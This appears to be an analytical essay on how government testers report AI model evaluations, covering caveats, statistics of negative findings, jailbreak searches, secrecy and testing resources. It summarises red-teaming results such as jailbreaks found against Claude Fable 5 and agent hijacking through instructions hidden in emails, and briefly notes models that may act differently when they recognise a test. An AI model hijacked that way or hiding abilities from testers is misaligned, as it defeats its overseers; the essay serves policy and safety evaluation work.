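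The caveat about comparisons is harder for readers to apply, because the disclaimer says the report "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", yet both headline cyber findings compare o1 with the best reference model. The testers gave better guidance later in the report, where they explained that their agent software might suit some models more than others and that they had mostly not adjusted for differences in running costs, either of which might have distorted the ranking.

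### Four reports from 2026

The official reports on Claude Mythos Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain fewer general disclaimers and more technical detail.

| Limit | o1 report, 2024 | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers only certain domains | Mythos Preview: claim limited to small, weakly defended networks. Kimi K3: overall cyber estimate based on one benchmark of 41 tasks |
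| Time and computing | "Limited period" of access | Token or message limits for many tests, but no working days or staff numbers |
| Version | No claims about other versions of o1 | GLM-5.2: a compressed version on the US center's own servers, with a warning that other hosts may give different results |
| Method | Error bars leave out the effect of agent design | GLM-5.2: a warning that the center's scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' |
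| Comparison | Not reliable | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about eight months behind, with equal token budgets and the same scaffolding |
| Safety | Explicit refusal to judge | No verdict and no disclaimer |

The best of the new hedges are too specific to the tests they describe to be copied unchanged into another report. AISI stated that Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the cyber ranges, that its performance was still improving at that limit, and that more tokens would probably improve it further. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI had tried to get past the refusals only with prompts, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

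A report can state a test limit precisely and still leave readers unsure how much the limit allows. For two of its agent tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI set a limit of one million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new, would use only 830,000 weighted tokens (200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000). CAISI's limit may therefore allow far more tokens than a plain limit of one million, and readers cannot compare it directly with AISI's budgets. CAISI also gave no general warning that a higher limit might raise the scores.

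Government reports sometimes express uncertainty vaguely or inconsistently. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, the best of them at cyber tasks and the most resistant to hijacking, but it did not state how probable any of these judgments was. The error bars for ExploitBench in that report show one standard error. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3, published two weeks later, used 95% confidence intervals for the same benchmark, which are about twice as wide as one-standard-error bars for the same data.

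The reports also omit some important limits. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview does not name the checkpoint AISI tested, and a newer checkpoint soon solved the range that the first had failed. A warning about versions, which the o1 report had included, would have helped readers more than most of the post's caveats. None of the four reports gives the staff time spent on elicitation, although too little of it is one of the most likely reasons for a score to be too low.

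The Kimi K3 report from UK AISI and CAISI accurately called its results "preliminary", because AISI planned a fuller test once the weights were public. However, the joint page still called them preliminary after an update on 12 August. The page's warning that the simulated network had no active defenders closely follows the wording of the Mythos Preview post. This warning is becoming standard text, but it is accurate in both cases because the two tests used the same network.

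The caveats have become more precise about computing and targets but less informative about time. The explicit refusal to judge safety has disappeared, although none of the four reports calls a model safe. Omitting it makes some sense for Chinese open-weight models, whose release neither government controls. It is riskier for an American model, because readers may mistake a list of measured abilities for official clearance.

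### A negative finding, rewritten

CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "never successfully hijacked by publicly available agent hijacking attacks". In such an attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an agent work for them. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks for each of 12 combinations of malicious task and hiding place, but the report does not give the number of scenarios in the final test. "Never" would be accurate whether there were no hijackings in 12 independent scenarios, which would be compatible with a hijacking rate of up to 22%, or none in 1,200, which would lower that limit to 0.25%.

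The Kimi K3 report allows a more exact statement. UK AISI / CAISI wrote that the model "failed to develop exploits that achieved arbitrary code execution", meaning that it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, and gave the count as 0 of 41. A fuller version might read:

> Kimi K3 made one attempt at each of 41 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages per attempt. We used the developer's hosted version with its safeguards on, and did not train the model further. It never achieved arbitrary code execution. If its true success rate on similar tasks were 7%, 41 attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. If the rate were 1%, they would include no successes about two times in three.

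Some of these details are assumptions that the testers would need to confirm. The 300-message limit comes from CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, and "0/41 samples" most naturally means one attempt per task. The report does not mention any extra training. The 7% figure also treats the tasks as independent, although all 41 involve flaws in the same component of Chrome.

The definition of a success rate in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* can serve as a checklist: procedure, tasks, environment, software and budget. The rewritten finding covers the procedure, tasks and budget, but it needs one more sentence describing the scaffolding and the virtual environment in which the agent worked. It separates the benchmark result (no successes on 41 tasks) from the estimate for similar tasks (7%), in line with NIST's guidance on the statistics of AI testing.

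The fuller wording also shows what the test can establish. The most capable models solved about half the tasks, and a model with that ability would almost never fail all 41. Kimi K3's failure on all of them is therefore strong evidence that it was well behind those models in this set-up, but much weaker evidence that a patient attacker could not get a single working exploit from it.

### How a caveat disappears

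Accounts of a test can falsely reassure people without containing any false statements. A testing body reports a limited finding, the developer summarises it in a system card (its own safety report on a model), and a press release or speech shortens the summary. Each version may be defensible, but people who see only the last one cannot tell which qualifications were left out along the way.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic reported in the model card that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, for single-turn conversations within hours. Within days, AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent.

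Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. It reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It warned that someone would probably find one eventually, but did not mention AISI's partial success. Quartz (2026) reported the thousands of hours and the absence of a universal jailbreak, but its account of the testing left out the warning.

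Anthropic's claim may well be correct, because AISI's jailbreak may not have been universal. The record is also better than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which CNAS says AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours. But the news report does not mention that government testers had made substantial progress within days.

The hours of testing put a rough upper limit on how often people find universal jailbreaks. If they find them at a constant average rate, a search of H hours without success rules out, at the 95% level, any rate above about 3/H per hour. If the testers had spent 3,000 hours (Anthropic said only "thousands"), the limit would be one discovery per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours might still expect to find as many as ten. The real rate is unlikely to be constant, because testers build on partial successes such as AISI's.

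Anthropic again cited a government finding when it announced the model's return. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) stated that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a report of this test, so the public has the verdict only in the words of Anthropic, which benefited from it. Readers cannot tell from this phrase how many attacks the researchers tried or how much time they had. Anthropic's more specific claim, that its new filter blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases, is easier to assess but provides little evidence about other techniques.

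As a partial remedy, the same announcement proposes a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Readers would have learned more from scores for AISI's jailbreak than from knowing that nobody had found a "universal" one. But the developers would be helping to write the standard for their own products, so outside testers would need to do some of the scoring.

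An anonymous post on the social media app Damus (2026) quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that CAISI's report on Kimi K3 showed the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". The test supports this for cyber ability, but the quoted statement leaves out that the results were preliminary and covered only cyber tasks. It also leaves out that Kimi K3 had completed a whole simulated attack once and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits.

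Politicians who cite a report sometimes keep its hedges. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the same test in a letter to Lutnick and called it preliminary in one of his questions. He used its finding about weak safeguards, which suited his argument, while Lutnick used its finding about the American lead. OpenAI added a caveat to its GPT-6 Astra system card after publication.

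These two cases show why a testing body should state the main limit in the same sentence as the finding. "Kimi K3 trailed the best US models on the two cyber tests we could run" is harder to misuse than a headline about capability followed by a separate list of limitations. Two cases cannot show how often others drop official caveats, and neither is evidence that a misleading summary harmed anyone.

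### Why a test result is not a certificate

A certificate would go further than any of these reports by declaring a model acceptable for use. *Under the radar* (2024), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that evaluations alone cannot support such a judgement. The institute reviewed the literature and, in early 2024, interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society. It concluded that safety also depends on who uses a model, through what interface and with which tools. Small changes, such as further training by a customer, can remove safety features. Developers can also train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that make it look best.

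Government testers can avoid some of these problems by choosing their own tests and keeping the questions private. The institute identified a deeper difficulty that they cannot remove. AI testing, unlike safety testing in aerospace and medicine, has little theory to help explain when a result will apply elsewhere. The institute also found no agreed terminology or set of methods, so two certificates might have meant quite different things.

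In the o1 report, AISI and its American partner described their methods as still evolving rapidly. It would therefore be premature for them to certify a model based on the results. Their caveats have since become more precise, but the 2026 reports give no sign that either body has worked out how to turn scores into a verdict on safety.

The Ada Lovelace Institute considered three uses of evaluations. It ranked exploring risks as the most workable, investigating a particular model or company second, and supporting a licensing scheme last. It thought that more research could overcome many of the weaknesses of evaluations.

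Some of the experts interviewed doubted that evaluations always changed what companies did. Two later cases suggest that some evaluations do lead to changes. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports Anthropic's September 2025 account of giving government researchers early safeguards, non-public configurations and data from its filters. According to that account, the researchers' findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences. Both accounts come from the companies, but they describe a benefit that does not depend on certification, because fixing a flaw is useful even if nobody can estimate how many others remain.

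The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes accrediting evaluators. Accreditation would certify a tester's competence and independence, not a model's safety, so it could begin before the science can support safety certificates. The proposal says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. That overlooks government testing, but when government bodies do not publish their results, the public has little to rely on besides tests by companies and their chosen vendors.

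### The halt to American publication

According to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new executive order into effect. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report and the joint Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, but by November ABC News was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

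Both July reports covered Chinese open-weight models. If a government publishes mainly on foreign models that trail domestic ones, readers get a distorted picture of what its testers find, even if every report is accurate. In August, Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study these subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report fits that account because it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but not censorship.

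Changes in the center's supervision make such gaps harder to interpret. The White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings, while supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result, but readers who see only selected reports could not easily detect such a change.

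The second American testing route has been even less open. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models were classified. The White House would not publish the framework either, although it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The government released 132 pages of records in September after the non-profit Protect Democracy sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

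Secrecy also hides shortages of resources. CISA is one of the three agencies responsible for the classified tests. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA may have enough specialists to compensate, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without a report on the tests.

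### What an unpublished test can tell the public

An unpublished test may still protect people. Testers can warn a developer privately, and officials can ask it to delay a release. What the public can infer from the release of a model depends on three things: the chance t that the government tested it, the test's sensitivity s, and the chance b that officials would have visibly intervened if they had found a danger. With a prior probability π and no false alarms,

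P(danger when officials do not intervene) = π(1 − tsb) / [π(1 − tsb) + (1 − π)]

For a prior of 10% and a test with 50% sensitivity, the results are:

| What the public can assume | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|
| The government tested the model and would certainly have intervened | 5.3% |
| It tested the model and had a 50% chance of intervening | 7.7% |
| It had an 80% chance of testing and a 50% chance of intervening | 8.2% |
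| It would not have intervened whatever it found | 10% |

The first row matches the figure for a published clean result. In practice, the public knows none of the three values well. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center was only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It attributes the restrictions to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders. If so, official approval of a model is weak evidence that government testers found nothing wrong with it.

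Testers have good security reasons to keep parts of a test secret. Publishing a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw would help attackers. Published test questions could end up in training data, and a developer who knew a threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Foreign spies might also use a public finding that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking to decide which weights to steal. Even the Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants more transparency from developers, suggests that regulators keep some test details confidential.

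These reasons do not apply equally to everything in a report. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the Republican senator accepts the NSA's role and the danger of theft or sabotage by foreign states. But he asks the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators ask for an explanation of how the government decides to restrict models, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

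The same division could work for test reports. The public part could give the model version, area tested, dates, type of access, number of attempts and token limits. The annex could hold the tasks, thresholds and successful attacks. METR took a similar approach at Anthropic when it listed the important evidence it could not discuss, and UK AISI disclosed that it had tested o1's biological abilities but withheld the findings.

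Officials might object that withholding a result can reveal it. If they published only the clean results, readers would soon learn that a withheld result was an alarming one. They could avoid this by making the same decision about publication for every model in a sensitive area, whatever the outcome. The public would then know how thoroughly the government had tested for a danger, but not whether it had found one.

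## What staffing, access and time would make a negative finding credible

The work a test requires depends on the claim testers want to make. One valid success is enough to claim that they found a hazard. To claim that a model is no more able than model X on certain tasks, they need a fair comparison. To claim that it cannot do Y within budget B, they have to try hard to make it do Y. To claim that its safeguards withstand effort E, they need skilled attackers to spend at least that much effort trying to break them. A claim that the model is safe to release requires all of this, plus evidence that testing the model cannot provide. Official texts and recent proposals specify minimums for some of this work.

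### Minimums in official texts and proposals

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, has the most detailed minimums. Developers who sign it agree to give their evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, so the figure is a guide, and a new kind of test may need longer.

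The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular danger, but it sets no headcount. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, a published evaluation method of one's own, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Teams must have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, though the Code specifies no amount. They must also have engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Their access includes, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

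Outside evaluators get similar terms, and the developer needs permission to store or analyse their test data. But if a developer searches for a qualified outside evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, it can go ahead without one as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. A shortage of evaluators can therefore mean that no outside test takes place.

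In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives agencies up to 30 days with a covered model before its release to trusted partners. That is about 21 business days, close to the European period of 20, but the European figure is a minimum and the American one is a maximum. In that time testers can run automated tests, spend two or three weeks on elicitation and check the results. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have been long enough for the eight-week laboratory phase of the biology trial by Hong and colleagues if it had been prepared in advance.

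In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of wait, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period. The wait itself would not stop the company from selling the model or give testers access to it. It would help testers only if combined with outside testing and evaluators based inside companies, two other principles for legislation proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Testers could then have 43 to 64 business days to study a model before the developer could use it to improve later ones.

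*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, of the three main proposals in Congress in early December 2026, only the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. A developer releasing four frontier models a year would release six in that time.

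### What each claim requires

In the table below, an asterisk marks a rough estimate that does not come from any source.

| Claim | Staff | Access | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We found a hazard | One or two specialists who can confirm it* | The public product is often enough | A few successful runs | Hours to a few days* |
| No more able than model X on these tasks | Two to four engineers* | Both models, on equal terms and without refusals | The same budget for both; about $16,000 for 780 cyber attempts on each, at AISI's average price | One to two weeks, the AI Security Institute's figure for automated tests with checks and reporting |
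| Cannot do Y within budget B | Five to ten people*, with the qualifications in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Helpful-only version, reasoning text and the developer's own results; fine-tuning if attackers could do it | B on every run, and several times B on some* | At least 20 business days, from the same Code; six to eight weeks for a new method* |
| Safeguards withstand effort E | Experienced attackers, and a specialist who can judge the answers | Release version, with the option of switching off each safeguard | Small compared with staff costs* | At least four times E, as calculated below* |
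| Safe to release | All of the above for every major danger, plus risk modellers | Employee-like access to the developer's evidence, and intelligence about attackers | All of the above | No fixed period, because monitoring has to continue after release |

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no design difference that would materially raise the risk. A two-week government test could check the scores but not the other conditions.

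The Code also limits which models can serve as a reference. The developer needs full information about the reference model, including its parameters, which usually rules out a competitor's closed model. The reference must also have gone through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. Without the assessment requirement, each new model could serve as the reference for the next. If each scored one point higher than the last, ten releases would add ten points without a full assessment.

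Extra attempts are a cheap way to strengthen the evidence that a model cannot do Y. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the testers' methods can bring out the ability, and that each attempt then succeeds 10% of the time. Twenty-eight independent attempts would give a sensitivity of 90% and cost between $280 and $1,680, at the $10 to $60 per run that AISI reported for long cyber runs. But more attempts cannot make up for poor methods, and improving the methods is expensive because it takes skilled people and better access.

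Claims about safeguards need far more labour. The formula for the Fable 5 jailbreak search works here too: H person-weeks without a success rule out a discovery rate above about 3/H per week. To show that an attacker who spends E person-weeks has a chance of success no higher than q, testers therefore need

H ≥ 3E / −ln(1 − q)

This comes to 4.3 times E for a 50% chance and 28 times E for a 10% chance. The Code contains a rare official description of an attacker's effort: ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It is meant for setting security standards against model theft, not for testing safeguards against misuse, but it still gives a useful sense of scale. If "several months" means three, E is about 130 person-weeks. Testers would then have to work for about 560 person-weeks without a success to support the 50% claim and 3,700 to support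 the 10% claim, or about 12 and 80 working years.

If eight testers work for four weeks (32 person-weeks) and find nothing, they can claim only that an attacker who spends about one person-week has less than a 10% chance of success. Better access can strengthen this claim. If testers who can switch off individual safeguards and cannot be banned get five times as much done in a week as an outsider, they could make the same claim about an attacker who spends between five and six weeks. Attackers who share methods could have a higher chance of success.

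The number of models adds to the demand for staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring tests before release constrains developers only to the extent that the US center has the staff and tools to keep up. It counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four models a year and the center spent 32 person-weeks testing every model in each of three areas of danger, it would need 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 42 full-time testers. At an assumed $250,000 per person, they would cost slightly more than the center's whole budget of $10 million, even without the work of writing new tests. A draft bill called GAAIA would authorise $100 million a year, according to the legal research group LawAI, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

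### Days or stopping rules

A test can end after a fixed number of days or when the evidence meets a stopping rule. A fixed period is easy to write into an agreement and lets a developer plan its release, but it gives a minor update as much time as a model that has just set records, and testers can use all of it without learning much. If testers use a stopping rule, they have to choose it in advance, since otherwise they could stop as soon as they liked the result.

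Testers could continue each run until scores stop rising with more computing, the idea behind AISI's "minimum informative budgets". If 59 independent long runs produce no late success, testers can rule out a late-success rate above 5%. Those runs would cost about $600 at AISI's average price. This rule helps testers avoid stopping a run too soon, but scores can also level off because the prompts or tools are poor.

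Agreement between independent teams helps with that problem if the teams use different methods. For safeguards, it can even give an estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds a weaknesses, another finds b, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ ab / m

Suppose two teams find 12 and 10 weaknesses, with six in common. The estimated total is 20, and they have found 16, so about four remain. With only two in common, the estimated total rises to 60, and about 40 would remain. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are so obscure that both teams tend to miss them. When both teams find nothing, there is no overlap to measure, and readers have to judge from the methods how independent the tests were.

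The most direct check is to see whether the method finds an ability known to be present, such as a skill that another group has trained a model to hide. If the testers found all five of five hidden skills, the test's sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. Finding ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%, and 29 out of 29 would raise it to 90%.

Few testing bodies could prepare 29 such models for every kind of danger, and nobody could do so during a 30-day window. But they could do it once or twice a year and reuse the result until models or methods changed substantially. A check that takes less work uses old models. A team that had never seen the scaffolding that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% could try to match the higher figure in 20 days. Both checks cover only skills that somebody already knows how to bring out, so they probably overstate how well a team would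 detect new ones.

The best arrangement would probably combine a minimum period like the Code's 20 business days, stopping rules agreed beforehand, and a maximum period so that a test cannot hold up a release indefinitely. If the maximum period ended before the test had met the stopping rules, the testers would report which rules it had not met. A finding of no success is much weaker if scores were still rising at 50 million tokens than if they had levelled off.

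### Can testing ever set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart object that testers cannot know whether they have found the best way to use a model, and this objection applies to all these rules. Scores can level off under one method and rise again under another. Two teams can miss the same skill, and skills deliberately hidden in a model for a practice exercise may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

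Many decisions do not need proof that an ability is absent. A company deciding whether to offer a model to the public might need to know whether an unskilled person with $10,000 and a month could use it to attack a small business. Testers can imitate that person, give themselves a larger budget and better tools, and report what happened. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* takes this approach when it asks evaluators to match the elicitation of relevant attackers. A bounded claim can also support a decision to release a model to a few approved partners while testing continues.

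A negative finding needs an expiry date. If the price of a given amount of AI work halves every six months, then in a year an attacker with $10,000 could buy what costs $40,000 today. For the finding to hold for a year, testers would have to spend four times the attacker's budget and also allow for better methods.

The reply is weakest for open-weight models and for models that might act against their operators. Published weights stay available while computing gets cheaper and methods improve, so no budget B stays realistic for long. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker whose budget and skill the testers could match. The objection therefore rules out concluding from testing alone that a model is "safe to release", but it is much weaker against a claim about what a particular kind of attacker can do with a hosted model over the next few months.

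### Evaluators inside the company

Some proposals would replace the short visit with permanent access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before it sells it, and some of the most serious loss-of-control risks could arise during that time, before the test takes place. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is hard for outsiders with limited access to check. Apollo Research has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points hold regardless of who makes them.

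In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes also reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

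Embedding evaluators with the developer makes a negative finding more credible, mainly because they can start early and learn how the developer gets the best results from its model. They can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, to look for signs that it acts differently when it recognises a test. An embedded team has to learn the company's systems only once, whereas a visiting team with 20 working days loses a quarter of them if it spends the first week getting tools to work.

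Evaluators who use the developer's tools and talk to its staff every day may come to share its assumptions and miss the same dangers. If so, their agreement with the company's own tests adds little evidence. A separate government team with its own private tasks would be a useful check on them, even if it had less access.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An audit firm that earns much of its income from one AI company would have trouble meeting that definition. Government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act would avoid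 this commercial conflict but could still face pressure from ministers or officials.

### Making scarce staff go further

A testing body can do much of its work before a model arrives. The AI Security Institute runs its prepared tests on public models to get figures for comparison, and it recommends tests that give partial credit. If successive models complete 5, 12 and then 20 steps of a 32-step attack, testers can see that full success may be close and reserve specialists for the next release. Pass-or-fail scoring would give all three models zero. But advance work cannot replace elicitation on the new model, and tests become less useful as models learn to solve them or the answers leak.

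Testing during development spreads the work over a longer period. The institute suggests starting when a model in training first exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks. A team could then spend eight weeks testing early versions and two weeks quickly rerunning its tests and trying new attacks on the finished safeguards, so the release would wait two weeks instead of ten. As with any proxy model, the final tests must be able to detect abilities that later training adds.

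Monitoring after release can detect behaviour too rare for any test to find, such as something that happens once in 100,000 uses. A popular model will soon handle enough requests for it to occur, but someone still has to recognise it. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, developers must report a model's role in serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and in a serious cybersecurity breach within five. These periods start when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so an incident that nobody notices has no deadline. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first harm, and developers cannot rely on it for open-weight models that run on other people's computers.

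The government could also borrow staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the US Department of Defense use federally funded research and development centres as assessors for the tests under Executive Order 14409. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work mainly for government sponsors. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

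The proposal responds to a weakness in the order, which lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. A second group of experts could catch mistakes. But the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. Their staff might also have general experience in AI and cybersecurity, but few might know how to get the best performance from a new frontier model.

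The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. The 30-day limit makes time the harder problem. If transferring the model and agreeing on a report took five business days, almost a quarter of the window would be gone. The centres would probably be more useful between releases, when they could build private tasks, train models with hidden skills and measure how reliably testers detect those skills.

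### The cost of delay

A longer test can delay income for the developer and benefits for users. Some of those users are defenders, such as the organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, and a delay leaves such flaws unfixed for longer. If only one company has to wait, its customers may also switch to a competitor whose model has been tested less.

Whether more testing is worth the delay depends on how many extra dangers it would catch. Let π be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous model gets out, and C the cost of each week's delay. If w more weeks raise the test's sensitivity from s₁ to s₂, and finding the danger prevents the loss, the extra time is worthwhile when

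π(s₂ − s₁)L > wC

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, four extra weeks of testing that raise sensitivity from 50% to 90% are worthwhile when the possible loss is more than 100 times the weekly cost of delay. If the chance is 1%, the loss must be more than 1,000 times that cost. For a loss of $100 billion, Righetti's rough figure for one year's added harm from engineered epidemics, the break-even cost of delay is $1 billion a week at a 10% chance of danger and $100 million a week at 1%. These figures depend on the assumed improvement in sensitivity, but they support spending more time testing models that are more likely to be dangerous.

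Developers sometimes accept delays. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

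The effect on technical progress may be much smaller. Lifland, whose organisation favours slowing AI development, estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty.

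A testing window before release would mainly delay sales and users' access to the model, since developers could continue their research. Developers can shorten this delay by giving testers earlier access. For example, a developer that provides a helpful-only version four weeks before finishing its own safeguards may lose no time, because the government team can test the model's underlying abilities while the company completes its product.
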